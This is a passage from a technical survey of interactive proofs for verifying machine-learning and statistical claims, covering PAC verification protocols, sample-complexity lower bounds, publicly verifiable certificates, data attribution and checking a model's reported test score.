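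Suppose the prover lies about more than a fraction τ/4 of the labels for some position. This is the secret position i\* with probability 1/n, because H looks the same whichever position the verifier picked. The verifier's known examples are at random places among the answers for i\*, so they expose a lie with probability at least τ/4. The verifier therefore rejects with probability at least τ/(4n) per round, or 1 in 4,000.

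A prover that lies less than this for every position does not change the outcome, because it can spoil at most 2.5% of the votes for each position, which leaves a majority of at least 52.5% on average.

To get the total error below 5%, the verifier runs about 17,000 rounds and uses about 450,000 random examples for the search. The rounds can run in parallel, so two messages are enough. The honest prover has to supply about 10¹⁴ labels, which is polynomial in n and 1/τ but far more than specialists could provide.

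Finally, the verifier estimates the coefficient of every set on the list from its own random examples and outputs the sum of the parities, weighted by these estimates. For the class of t-sparse functions, it sets τ = ε/(4t). The output may have more than t terms, and its values need not be ±1. The original theorem achieves α = 1 for squared error. Caro, Hinsche and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* that when error is measured as the probability of a wrong label, the method gives α = 1 for parities but only α = 2 for sparse functions.

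The soundness proof relies only on the number of lies the prover tells and the chance of catching them, so it does not use LPN. The assumption that LPN is hard instead supports the claim that the verifier could not have done the job efficiently without a prover. If LPN had a fast algorithm, the protocol would still be sound, but the verifier might not need it.

### A sample size that does not grow with n

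The number of random examples in this protocol grows with the number of findings n. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (STOC 2024) removes this dependence. To find the t largest coefficients up to an error of ε, its verifier needs a number of random examples polynomial in t/ε, whereas the earlier protocol needed a number polynomial in t and n. Finding only the largest coefficient, up to a constant error, takes a constant number of examples.

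The new verifier estimates how large the largest coefficients are without locating them. It uses a few random strings to divide the 2ⁿ sets into a manageable number of cells, with enough cells that each probably contains at most one large coefficient. It then uses the values of f at groups of four related inputs to estimate the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in each cell.

Taking fourth powers suppresses the small coefficients. Suppose a cell contains one coefficient of 0.5 and 10,000 coefficients of 0.005. The squares add up to 0.5, half of it from the small coefficients. The fourth powers add up to 0.06251, and the fourth root of that, 0.500, is almost exactly the largest coefficient. The prover, which has run the full Goldreich–Levin algorithm, lists the sets with large coefficients, and the verifier checks this list against the sizes it has found.

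The verifier would need queries to learn the values of f at those groups of inputs, so it again gets them from the prover. It builds its list of Q queries around one random example whose label it knows, and puts that example at a random place in the list. Each query on its own is a uniformly random string, so the prover cannot tell which one is the known example. The verifier catches a single lie with probability only 1/Q, so it has to repeat the procedure about Q times. Overall it needs on the order of Q² random examples. The method works for any verifier that fixes its queries in advance and can build the rest of the list around a given example.

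The paper applies this approach to two further classes. One is the class of *k-juntas*, functions that depend on only k of the n bits, such as a diagnosis that rests on 10 out of 1,000 findings. The verifier first estimates L(H), the distance from f to the nearest junta, and then compares the proposed rule's error with that estimate. It needs 2ᵏ examples times a polynomial in k/ε, regardless of n. The prover's learning algorithm uses about k·2ᵏ·log(n)/ε² random examples, so the verifier needs fewer examples by a factor of only log n. That factor is about 10 for 1,000 findings, and the unspecified polynomial could easily cancel it.

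The other class consists of constant-depth circuits of polynomial size with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. When the paper appeared, learning these circuits from random examples alone was a long-standing open problem, even when some circuit fits the labels perfectly. An agnostic learner that used only random examples would also solve LPN in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. The verifier succeeds in quasi-polynomial time with a prover that can make queries.

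The accuracy is poor, however, because the loss may exceed that of the best circuit by a factor polynomial in log n. For 1,000 findings, log₂ n is about 10, so even a factor of log₂ n would turn a loss of 1% into 10%. With a higher power of log n, the guarantee is useful only if the best circuit is almost perfect.

### Query delegation

A simpler protocol works when unlabelled data are cheap and only the labels are expensive. This is a common situation in medicine, where a hospital may have an archive full of scans that no specialist has examined. Goldwasser and colleagues call the method *query delegation*:

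1. The verifier sends the prover a large batch of unlabelled inputs.
2. The prover returns a label for each.
3. The verifier compares some of these labels with labels it has obtained independently.
4. If it finds no lie, it trains a model on the whole batch.

The number of checks depends on how many false labels the training can tolerate. If a fraction ε/4 of the labels is wrong, the measured loss of every rule shifts by at most ε/4. The rule that looks best is then at most ε/2 worse than it would be otherwise, which leaves ε/2 for sampling error. A prover that falsifies more than ε/4 of the labels passes k random checks with probability at most (1 − ε/4)ᵏ. With ε = δ = 0.05, about 240 checks are enough, whatever the VC dimension of the class, whereas learning a class with VC dimension 1,000 would take on the order of 400,000 labelled scans.

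The verifier saves labels but not computing time, since it has to train the model itself. It therefore needs an efficient algorithm for finding the best rule from random examples. Under the LPN assumption, no such algorithm exists for sparse functions, so verifying them requires the more elaborate Goldwasser protocol. There, the prover labels inputs that the verifier has constructed, which are more useful for the search than random ones.

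Query delegation also assumes that every input has one correct label. If two specialists disagree about a scan, an honest prover may fail a check because the hospital asked a different specialist than the prover did.

Another variant needs only one message. The prover labels a batch of inputs from a public random source and publishes the result, and anyone who can query a few of the labels can check it later. This would suit a published scientific claim, because the researchers would not have to be available to answer questions.

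The verifier could also delegate the training to the prover. In the 2024 paper, an honest prover with unlimited computing power finds the best rule by exhaustive search and uses the protocol from *Delegating Computation* to prove that it did so correctly. The verifier then needs only order 1/ε labelled examples, for any input distribution and even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. If one-way functions exist, nobody can learn that class efficiently, even with queries. If the honest prover need not be efficient, almost anything whose labels follow a fixed function can be verified efficiently, but no actual company could act as the prover.

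### Quantum provers

A quantum computer can find large Fourier coefficients without queries if it has *quantum examples*, states that contain all labelled inputs in superposition. A short quantum circuit applied to such a state succeeds with probability 1/2. When it succeeds, it outputs a random set T, and the probability of each set is its squared Fourier coefficient. For majority on three bits, each of the four sets with nonzero coefficients then appears with probability 1/4. Caro and colleagues asked how a client with an ordinary computer and ordinary random examples could check what a quantum server had learned this way.

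Their main protocol relies on Parseval's identity. The server sends a list of all sets with nonzero coefficients. The verifier estimates each coefficient from random examples and adds up the squares. For majority, the complete list gives a total of 1. If the server omits one of the four sets, the total is 0.75 and the verifier rejects the list. In general, the verifier accepts if the total is at least 1 − ε²/8, and its estimates are precise enough that no omitted coefficient can then exceed ε/2. It outputs the parity with the largest estimate. The protocol needs only one message, and the number of examples does not depend on n.

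This shortcut assumes that no nonzero coefficient is smaller than some known ϑ, since otherwise the list could become too long to check. With noisy labels, the verifier must also know the noise rate, because otherwise a dishonest server could blame noise for coefficients it left out. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped, the squares add up to (1 − 2η)², which is 0.64 for 10% noise.

The theorem still applies if the verifier knows only that the total lies between a² and b², but then ε must be at least 2√(b² − a²). If the hospital knows that the noise is between 5% and 10%, the smallest possible ε is 0.82, which is useless. To reach ε = 0.1 near 10% noise, it would have to know the noise rate to within about 0.08 percentage points. Caro and colleagues also proved that some such limit is unavoidable if the number of examples the verifier uses is to stay independent of n. If b is above 2/3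 and the total may lie anywhere between 0 and b², the number of examples needed to achieve an ε of b/3 or smaller grows at least in proportion to n.

The assumption that LPN is hard is again needed only for the claim that a client without a server cannot learn efficiently from noisy random examples. For noiseless examples under the promise about ϑ, Caro and colleagues knew of no hardness result. If the client can make only *statistical queries*, which return averages over the distribution up to some error, the claim needs no such assumption, because parities are provably hard to learn from these queries.

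The protocol did not allow for the errors that current quantum computers make. Ma, Su and Deng (2024), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning Advantages with Noises*, added an error-correcting step that runs on an ordinary computer. It builds the candidate sets one bit at a time and assigns each noisy measurement to the nearest candidate. The number of measurements grows only with log n, but the method tolerates a flip rate of at most ε²/10 per measured bit, which is 0.1% for ε = 0.1. Their verifier also needs the coefficients to be sparse.

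### Uniform inputs

Apart from query delegation and the protocol with an unlimited prover, all these results assume that every n-bit string is equally likely as an input. For the hospital, this would mean that each finding is present in half of all patients, independently of the others. Real findings are strongly correlated, and most combinations never occur.

The assumption is needed in two places. First, Parseval's identity holds for averages over all inputs. Suppose two findings always occur together in the hospital's patients, and f equals the first. Measured on those patients, f has a coefficient of 1 at both {1} and {2}, so the squares of these two alone add up to 2. A server could then leave out large coefficients and still pass the test on the total.

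Second, the verifier can hide its known examples only because they look like its other requests. The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol constructs uniformly random strings. If the known examples were records of real patients, a dishonest seller could recognise them as the only plausible cases on the list, label them correctly and lie about the rest. An honest seller would also have trouble, because a random combination of findings may describe no possible patient and so have no correct label.

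Query delegation avoids both problems by sending inputs to the prover from the same distribution as the verifier's own examples. A quantum prover would not remove the restriction. Caro and colleagues proved that for arbitrary distributions, their quantum examples reduce the data needed for learning by at most a logarithmic factor, and that a verifier with a quantum prover still needs at least on the order of √d examples.

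## From classifiers to general statistical claims, 2022–2026

Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that for every class of VC dimension d, a verifier with random examples from an arbitrary distribution needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, whatever the prover. Learning takes about d/ε², so a prover can at best replace d with √d. For d = 1,000,000, this reduces the number of examples by at most a factor of 1,000, up to a constant. The same paper extended verification from classifiers to other computations on data, and several later papers have extended it further.

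### The limit of √d/ε² examples

The proof takes d points that the class can label in every possible way, makes them equally likely, and compares two populations. In the first, each label is a fair coin toss, so every rule has a loss of 1/2. In the second, each example's label matches a secret, randomly chosen labelling of the points with probability 1/2 + 4ε, so the best rule has a loss of 1/2 − 4ε.

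A sample with no repeated points looks the same whichever population it came from, because the secret labelling is random. Repeated points help a little, since two labels at the same point agree slightly more often in the second population. Suppose d = 10,000 and the labels follow the secret labelling 55% of the time. A sample of 14,000 examples contains about 10,000 pairs at the same point. About 5,050 of these pairs agree, instead of 5,000, but the count typically varies by about 50 by chance. The difference therefore only starts to become detectable at about this sample size, which is of order √d/ε². Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that no test can succeed with substantially fewer examples. This is a form of *uniformity testing*, which asks whether all outcomes (here, all combinations of point and label) are equally likely.

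A verification protocol for the class would solve this task too. The tester plays both parties:

1. It gives the verifier examples from the unknown population. It gives the honest prover examples with coin-toss labels, which it can generate itself.
2. If the verifier rejects, the tester decides for the second population.
3. If the verifier outputs a rule, the tester measures the rule's loss on fewer than 3/ε² fresh examples. It decides for the second population if the loss is at most 1/2 − 2ε, and otherwise for the first.

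In the first population the prover's examples are genuine, so by completeness the verifier usually outputs a rule, which has a loss of 1/2. In the second population the prover uses the wrong data, so it counts as a dishonest prover. By soundness the verifier then usually rejects or outputs a rule with a loss of at most 1/2 − 3ε. The tester is therefore right more often than not, so the verifier must use about as many examples as Paninski's bound requires.

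This argument applies to provers that know the distribution perfectly and to verifiers that may output rules from outside the class. However, the constant is small. In the July 2026 journal version, Mutreja and Shafer give the bound as (0.005·√d − 3)/ε², which is positive only if d exceeds 360,000.

### A nearly matching protocol

Mutreja and Shafer's identity-testing protocol comes close to this limit for rules that label d ranges of a measurement as diseased, using on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. In its description, the prover divides the measurement scale into 12d/ε intervals of equal weight, and the verifier tests that the description is within ε/6 of the truth.

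The description treats all patients in an interval as if they had the same measurement. For a given rule, this can cause errors only in intervals that contain an end of one of the rule's ranges. At most 2d intervals do, and their combined weight in the description is at most ε/6. Even after adding the error that the test allows, the computed loss of every rule is within ε/2 of its true loss. The rule with the lowest computed loss is therefore at most ε worse than the best rule.

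The honest prover needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples. For d = 10,000, ignoring ε, that is 100 million, compared with a trillion in the 2020 protocol.

Goldwasser and colleagues' random class allows no such saving when the verifier must output a rule from the class. Mutreja and Shafer think that some classes probably require about d examples even without this restriction.

### Verifying the result of an algorithm

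A company that trains a neural network usually cannot prove that its training method finds a nearly optimal network. It can only point out that the method tends to work. Mutreja and Shafer therefore changed the benchmark. For a chosen algorithm A, the verifier must end up with a result h that satisfies

L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε,

where h_A is the output of A on the client's population and E is the average over A's random choices and data. The benchmark is an average because the verifier has too little data to run A and cannot know how well any particular run went. The result need not be a classifier, and L can be any measure of quality between 0 and 1.

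One of their examples concerns networks of points and lines. A *vertex cover* is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm finds a cover at most twice as large by repeatedly picking a line that its current set does not touch and adding both ends. On a chain of four points, it finds the best cover, with two points, if it starts with the middle line, and takes all four points if it starts with an end line. A guarantee of "at most twice the minimum" would allow four points in both cases, but the new definition requires the prover to match what the greedy algorithm achieves on the given network. If a client sees only randomly chosen lines, and each point has at most a constant number of lines, verification takes about √n lines for n points. Without a prover, the client needs about n lines even to be sure of a nearly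 complete cover at most twice the minimum size.

Their general theorem covers algorithms that use data only through statistical queries answered to within τ, and that may base each query on earlier answers. The verifier runs the algorithm itself but sends each batch of queries to the prover.

The number of examples needed depends on how finely a batch of questions divides the population. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions can divide patients into 1,024 groups, whereas ten cut-offs on one measurement produce only 11. If the prover states the weight of every group, the verifier can calculate all the answers from those weights and needs only an identity test on the groups to check them. With at most s groups per batch, this takes on the order of √s/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, plus about 1/ε² to compare results. If a batch includes a question about every possible combination of s groups,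 answering it without a prover takes on the order of s/τ² examples.

A statistical query can return any answer within τ of the true value, and an algorithm's result may depend on which answer it gets. Mutreja and Shafer point out that the last digits of an allowed answer could even encode the solution to the whole problem. Their theorem therefore benchmarks the verifier's result against what the algorithm would achieve with the least helpful allowed answers.

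### Checking a long analysis after it has ended

A long series of questions needs far more data if each one depends on earlier answers. An analyst who reuses the same records can combine findings that happen to look predictive there into a rule that fits only those records. The best known methods for answering k such questions to within τ use on the order of √k/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the growth with √k is essentially unavoidable.

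Once the analysis is over, the questions are fixed, so a verifier with ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²) fresh examples can check all k answers at once. For a million questions and τ = δ = 0.05, this is about 3,500 examples, while √k/τ² is 400,000.

Ngo and Kim turn this observation into a certificate that the prover publishes once in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026). Mutreja and Shafer independently give the same saving for an interactive setting in the journal version of their paper. They also show when identity testing needs fewer examples than a direct check. If each batch contains all 2^d combinations of d groups, a direct check needs about d/τ² examples and an identity test about √d/τ², ignoring the dependence on the number of batches.

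### One certificate for many verifiers

In an interactive proof, the seller has to answer each hospital's questions separately. Ngo and Kim's certificate needs no conversation. It lists every question the algorithm asked and the answer it received. A hospital that wants to check the published result does the following:

1. It reruns the algorithm and takes the answers from the list. If the algorithm asks a question that is not on the list, the hospital rejects.
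2. It compares the final result with the published one.
3. It estimates all the answers from its own patients, using examples that are independent of the certificate, and rejects if any answer is too far off.

The hospital's patients may differ from the seller's. If all the answers are also accurate for the hospital's patients, the list records a possible run of the algorithm on the hospital's own population, so the result is valid there. For example, if the seller's patients are older, the hospital can accept as long as the age difference changes none of the answers by much. Otherwise it rejects, even though the seller was honest. Ngo and Kim use the term *universal soundness* for the guarantee that an accepted result is valid for the verifier's own population. Completeness, the guarantee that the verifier accepts an honest prover, holds only for verifiers whose population matches the prover's.

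For algorithms that make no random choices, no hardness assumption is needed. The hospital needs on the order of log(k)/τ² examples, and the certificate is about k·log(1/τ) bits long. With a modest number of additional examples, the hospital can also check the certificate under *differential privacy*, a guarantee that the outcome reveals very little about any one patient.

A dishonest seller could try many coin tosses for the algorithm's random choices and publish a run in which the algorithm went wrong. In an interactive proof, the verifier would supply the coin tosses. Ngo and Kim replace them with the output of a hash function applied to the record so far (the Fiat–Shamir transformation). The proof treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, a perfectly random function that everyone can consult. A prover with unlimited time could still search for a record that produces favorable coin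 tosses, so this version is an argument system.

The guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of times the algorithm draws new random numbers, and the theorem allows only a constant number of draws. Training that starts from random weights and then proceeds deterministically needs one draw. Ordinary neural-network training picks a random batch of examples at every step, so the theorem does not cover it. The algorithm must also work when whoever answers the questions can see its random numbers, because the prover can now see them.

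None of this saves computing time, since the hospital repeats every step of the algorithm. Ngo and Kim show that statistical queries alone cannot generally solve this problem, even with interaction. If a verifier makes Q queries, about log(Q)/ε² examples are enough to answer them after the conversation. Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound is √d/ε² examples for any class of VC dimension d, so log Q must be at least of order √d. The number of queries is therefore exponential in √d, or something like 2¹⁰⁰ for d = 10,000. The protocol for ranges avoids this limitation because identity testing counts coincidences between pairs of patients, while a statistical query concerns only one patient at a time.

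### Testing only the differences that matter

Identity testing becomes hopeless when patients have many features. To test whether n yes-or-no findings are uniformly distributed, a verifier needs on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. Bun and colleagues avoid this by ignoring differences that no rule in a class F can detect. They define the *fooling distance* between two distributions P and Q as

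max over f in F of |Pr_P[f = 1] − Pr_Q[f = 1]|.

If F contained every possible rule, fooling distance would be total variation distance. If F has VC dimension d, a test based on fooling distance needs at most on the order of d/ε² examples, regardless of the number of features.

For PAC verification, the verifier tests the prover's description of the distribution against a class of events. Each event is that a particular rule in F gets the patient wrong. If the description passes, every rule in F has nearly the same loss under the described distribution as under the true one.

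Since learning also takes about d/ε² examples, the protocol helps only where a better test exists. An optimal test exists for ranges on a single measurement. For rules made of k disjoint boxes in n measurements, Bun and colleagues get a bound of k^(6/7)·logⁿ(k), multiplied by a large power of 1/ε. With two measurements and natural logarithms, k^(6/7)·log²(k) falls below k only when k exceeds about 10²⁴, ignoring constants and ε. Bun and colleagues also assume that the honest prover starts with a complete description of the distribution, and they leave open what resources the prover needs.

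Bun and colleagues also propose *testable* verification, a compromise between assuming a known input distribution and allowing any distribution. The protocols based on Fourier coefficients assume uniform inputs, so a hospital whose patients do not fit that assumption loses all protection. In testable verification, completeness still depends on the assumed distribution, but soundness must hold for every distribution. If the assumption is wrong, the hospital may fail to get a model, but it will rarely accept a bad one.

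They prove a lower bound for this setting in terms of *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the rules in F can fit random labels on m points from the assumed distribution. If this complexity is still above about 4ε at m points, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples, provided m is large compared with 1/ε⁴. Some rule in F can distinguish a random half of the m points from the assumed distribution, but a verifier with far fewer than √m examples hardly ever sees a point twice, so it does not detect that its data come from only half of them. As in Mutreja and Shafer's proof, the lower bound on verification then follows from running the protocol with a prover that works from the assumed distribution.

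### Strategies in bandits and games

A *multi-armed bandit* is a choice among n actions with unknown average payoffs, such as the articles a news site could show first. The site can learn an article's payoff only by showing it. If a consultant claims to have found the best article, the site cannot confirm this without trying nearly all of them, because an untested article might be better.

Christ, Reichman and Shafer (2025), in *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games*, avoid this obstacle by restricting the claim to *smooth* strategies, which choose actions at random, each with probability at most σ. The site compares the proposed strategy only with other smooth ones. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a single hidden success then adds at most σ to a strategy's average payoff.

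This makes spot checks effective. Suppose the consultant lists a payoff for each of a million articles, and σ is 1/1,000. If some smooth strategy does better than the list implies by 0.1, the consultant must have understated the payoffs of at least 100 articles. A random sample of about 30,000 articles has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. The site may have to try an article repeatedly to recognise a small understatement, which increases the total number of trials.

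The same idea extends to games in which each of k players has n actions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a bandit problem, so the verifier can handle the players separately. In slides on this work, Shafer (2025) bounds the number of payoff queries needed to verify an approximate equilibrium in smooth strategies at order knσ/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With σ = 1/√n this is k√n/ε², whereas the number of queries needed to find one without a prover is at least linear in n and is exponential in k. The reduction in queries disappears as σ approaches 1, the usual case in which a player simply picks the best action.

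### Data attribution

Suppose a developer pays hospitals for training scans according to how much each scan affects the finished model. *Data attribution* estimates this effect by giving each training example a score. Adding the scores of the included examples and subtracting those of the excluded ones predicts how a model trained on part of the data would behave. Good scores take a lot of computation because the most accurate methods retrain the model on many random subsets of the data.

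The developer could halve all the scores and save half the money. A hospital could measure how well the scores predict by training on order 1/ε² random subsets. But if it finds a mean squared error of 0.22, it can't tell whether honestly computed scores would have achieved 0.022. It needs to know the best possible error, as with the scan classifier.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) treats data attribution as a case of PAC verification. A training subset can be written as a string of bits, one per example, so the model's output is a function of that string and has Fourier coefficients. Attribution scores can account only for the coefficients at sets of at most one position, so the best possible error is the sum of the squares of all the others.

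An algorithm by Saunshi and colleagues estimates this sum without finding the scores. It trains models on pairs of subsets with correlation ρ and averages the product of each pair's outputs. In this average, the squared coefficient of a set of size j is weighted by ρʲ. Sets of two or more positions hardly contribute when ρ is small, so a curve fitted to the averages at a few small values of ρ gives the part that scores can explain. The algorithm subtracts this part from the total at ρ = 1.

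The choice of ρ determines how many retrainings are needed. A larger ρ makes the sets bigger, which distorts the estimate by about ρ², while a smaller ρ magnifies sampling noise by a factor of 1/ρ. With ρ around √ε, the distortion is about ε. The noise before magnification then has to be below ε^1.5, which takes on the order of 1/ε³ retrainings.

Karchmer and colleagues shift most of these retrainings to the prover. The verifier sends it a list of about 1/ε³ subsets with the random seeds to use, and the prover returns the trained models and the scores. The verifier then secretly picks about 1/ε² of the training runs at random, repeats them, and rejects if any result differs. For ε = 0.05, it would repeat 400 of 8,000 runs, ignoring constants and the dependence on δ. About 20 false results, or 1/ε, could go undetected, but the estimate of the best error tolerates about that many. This reduces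 the verifier's retrainings from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², whatever the size of the data set, and soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

### Models of practical size

These results mostly reduce the amount of data needed for verification, but for large neural networks the bigger obstacles are storage and computation. The protocols for ranges and boxes concern much simpler rules, and Mutreja and Shafer left networks trained by gradient descent for later work. A certificate in the style of Ngo and Kim would need little data. If each weight's gradient at each step counts as one query, training a billion weights for 100,000 steps takes 10¹⁴ queries, and the hospital could check them all to within 0.05 using about 7,200 examples. But the certificate would fill about 50 terabytes, and the hospital would have to go through every training step. The developer would also have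 to train without fresh randomness at each step.

Training-data attribution is practical only for small models. One earlier project trained three million small image classifiers to compute its scores, and Karchmer and colleagues acknowledge that retraining-based methods have not scaled to large models. Even with a prover, the verifier must train hundreds of models from scratch and be able to reproduce the prover's runs.

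The same protocol works for *component attribution*, which scores the internal parts of a trained model by their effect on one of its outputs. The verifier switches off random sets of parts and runs the model once for each set, with no retraining. A few hundred or a few thousand such runs are feasible even for a large model, provided the developer lets the verifier switch parts off.

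## Verifying the test results of a finished model

PAC verification compares a model with the best in its class. Sellers usually make the simpler claim that the finished model reaches a certain score on a certain test. The hospital can check such a claim alone, but it needs about 740 labelled scans to measure accuracy to within five percentage points and about 18,400 to measure it to within one. If a specialist has to judge every answer, the hospital would rather leave most of the work to the seller and check a small part of it. The protocols that make this possible grew out of earlier work on claims about probability distributions.

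### Claims about an unknown distribution

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) gave the first definition of an interactive proof about a distribution that the verifier can only sample. The prover claims that the distribution has some *property*, such as being uniform. Completeness is defined as usual, but soundness applies only if the distribution's total variation distance from every distribution with the property is at least ε. If the distribution lacks the property but is closer than ε to one that has it, the verifier may accept or reject.

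One protocol works for every property. The prover sends a complete description of the distribution, and the verifier checks it with an identity test, which takes about √N samples for N possible outcomes and a constant ε. The verifier can then compute whether the described distribution has the property without drawing more samples.

A prover does not always reduce the number of samples a verifier needs. A verifier working alone can test whether a distribution on N outcomes is uniform with about √N samples, and Chiesa and Gur proved that no prover can lower this number. As in Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, the verifier could simulate the honest prover itself, because there is only one uniform distribution on N outcomes.

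They also found that it matters whether the verifier keeps its coin tosses secret. If the verifier sends only its coin tosses, or only receives a single message, then the length of the conversation multiplied by the number of samples must be at least about the number of samples needed to test without a prover. With secret coin tosses, the verifier can check one property using a constant number of samples and about log N bits of conversation, while testing it without a prover takes about √N samples.

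Later work identified large families of properties for which a prover helps. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) covers *label-invariant* properties, which depend on how probable the outcomes are but not on which outcome has which probability. Examples are the number of different outcomes that occur, the entropy and the distance from the uniform distribution. Without a prover, estimating these for a distribution over N possible outcomes takes on the order of N/log N samples. With one, the verifier needs about √N samples and exchanges two messages with the prover. For a million possible outcomes, that is 1,000 samples instead of about 72,000, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. The honest prover needed more than polynomial time in this protocol, but *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) reduced its work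 to about N samples and polynomial time.

### What collision-resistant hashing adds

The protocol for arbitrary properties uses little data, but the verifier has to read N probabilities. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, first posted in September 2024, shorten the conversation with collision-resistant hashing:

1. The prover builds a binary tree with one leaf for each outcome and writes the outcome's probability on the leaf. Every higher node carries the sum of the probabilities below it and a hash of its children's labels. The prover sends only the label at the top, where the probability must be 1.
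2. The verifier draws samples and asks for the claimed probabilities of the outcomes it sees. For each one, the prover reveals the path from the leaf to the top, together with the neighbouring nodes, and the verifier checks the hashes and sums. With a million outcomes, a path has 20 steps.
3. The verifier uses these probabilities for an identity test. It also needs some samples from the claimed distribution, which it can draw by choosing random positions in the tree.
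4. The prover uses a short argument about a polynomial-time computation to show that the distribution in the tree has the property.

As in Kilian's argument system, the hardness assumption prevents an efficient prover from changing what it committed to, which here is the probabilities on the leaves. If it could change them, the prover could adapt each answer to the samples it had already seen.

The exchange takes four messages. The number of samples, the verifier's running time and the total length of the messages are each about √N/ρ². Here ρ is the gap between the distance at which the verifier must accept and the distance at which it must reject. The method works for every property that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, at least approximately, from a full description.

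The assumption shortens the conversation without restricting the class of properties. It does not reduce the number of samples needed, because sending the full description works with about √N/ρ² samples and no assumption. Herman and Rothblum also compare the method with their unconditional protocol for properties that an algorithm can check with little memory or in few parallel steps. That protocol needs more than N^0.9 samples, which for a million outcomes is over 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √N.

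The method also applies to training. Suppose a seller used a polynomial-time algorithm to find a model with nearly the lowest error in its class on a data set of N examples. A hospital can check that the error is this low with about √N/ε² random examples from the data set. The check does not cover patients who differ from those in the data set.

### When the prover also has little data

In the protocols from 2022 to 2024, the honest prover needs about N samples for a distribution over N outcomes, because it has to describe the distribution almost completely. Testing a property without proving the result to anyone often takes fewer. For example, about N^(2/3) samples are enough to test whether the distribution is uniform over some unknown subset of the outcomes. With a million outcomes, a company could run this test on about 10,000 samples but would need about a million to prove the result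 to someone else with these protocols.

*Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) showed that this is unavoidable. In any protocol for this property, either the verifier draws about as many samples as it would need without a prover, or the honest prover draws on the order of N. The proof turns any better protocol into a tester that needs no prover. The tester adds new outcomes to the domain, chooses their probabilities, and shuffles the names of all the outcomes. It then makes up the prover's sample using only the new outcomes. As long as this sample is small compared with N, the verifier's procedure cannot distinguish it from a genuine one. The tester therefore gets the right verdict using only the verifier's samples, so the verifier must draw at least as many as testing requires.

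The same is true of several other natural properties. It is also true of argument systems, so a hardness assumption does not help. Goldreich and Rothblum, in *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions*, found properties for which both parties need less data, but these properties are artificial.

Some claims take far fewer samples to verify than their opposites. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, proved that a verifier can confirm that a distribution is far from uniform with a constant number of samples. A game like the one for two graphs shows why this is possible. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to decide whether to send the prover a sample from the unknown distribution or a uniformly random outcome, then asks which it was. At a total variation distance of 0.9 from uniform, a prover that knows the distribution is right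 95% of the time. At a distance of 0.1, no prover is right more than 55% of the time, so a few dozen rounds are enough to distinguish the two cases. Canonne and colleagues argue that data sellers are more likely to claim that their data is far from uniform than the opposite, since nobody would pay for uniform noise.

A test score is also a property of a distribution, but one with only two outcomes, right and wrong. With N = 2, the factor √N no longer matters. The check is demanding because of the precision required and the work of judging each answer.

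### Checking a test score

In September 2026 Geoffroy Couteau, Nikolas Melissaris and Tamara Paris published protocols for this case in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. The paper counts collecting an input separately from running the model on it and judging the output. An evaluation rule f assigns each input x a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if the model classifies scan x correctly. The seller claims that the average of f over the hospital's patients is σ.

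The hospital must accept an honest seller if the true average is within ε_c of the claimed average σ, and it must reject if the true average is more than ε_f away from σ. The difference g = ε_f − ε_c is the *tolerance gap*. For example, if ε_c is one percentage point and ε_f is two, then g = 0.01.

The simplest version of the protocol takes one round:

1. The hospital draws about 1/g² random scans and sends them to the seller.
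2. The seller runs the model on all of them, has specialists judge the results, and returns a list of ones and zeros.
3. The hospital checks that the average of the list is close enough to σ.
4. The hospital picks about 1/g scans at random, evaluates them itself, and rejects if any result differs from the list.

Suppose the true average is more than ε_f away from σ. The average over a large enough sample will be within g/4 of the true average, so the seller has to falsify more than a fraction g/4 of the list to pass the check on the average. With g = 0.01, that is more than one entry in 400, so each spot check finds a false entry with probability at least 1/400.

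If we ignore constants, the seller needs 10,000 evaluations and the hospital needs 100 when g = 0.01. With the constants from the proof and an error probability of 5% at each step, these numbers rise to about 295,000 and 1,200. Couteau and colleagues also give a version with about log(1/g) rounds, in which the seller sends subtotals instead of the full list. This version needs the same number of evaluations, up to constants, but the seller's messages are much shorter.

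They proved that neither party can manage with substantially fewer evaluations. The hospital needs about 1/g evaluations because a true claim can become false when a random 1.5% of all inputs change from wrong to right. If the seller carries on as if nothing had changed, a hospital that evaluates far fewer than 100 inputs will probably miss all the changed ones and accept the false claim.

The prover can take over most of the evaluations, but the two parties together still need at least order 1/g². Otherwise, one person could play both parts and estimate an average with fewer evaluations than is statistically possible.

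### Fresh samples and generated data

The hospital evaluates only about 100 scans, but it still has to collect all 10,000. No protocol can reduce the number collected by more than a constant factor if the averages in question are well away from 0 and 1, even with more rounds or more evaluations. If the true accuracy is 83%, a dishonest seller can still say exactly what an honest seller would say if it were 81%. The hospital can detect the difference only from its own patients, and telling two such rates apart takes on the order of 1/g² patients.

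If the seller claims that the model never fails, a single failure refutes the claim, so about 300 scans are enough to detect a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

When the claimed accuracy is not close to 0% or 100%, the hospital can avoid collecting a large sample by using generated data. Suppose a public program turns any random string into an artificial scan. The hospital can specify 10,000 strings with one short seed, and the seller generates the scans and runs the model on them. The hospital generates only the 100 or so scans it wants to check, so it runs the generator on the order of 1/g times instead of collecting data from on the order of 1/g² patients.

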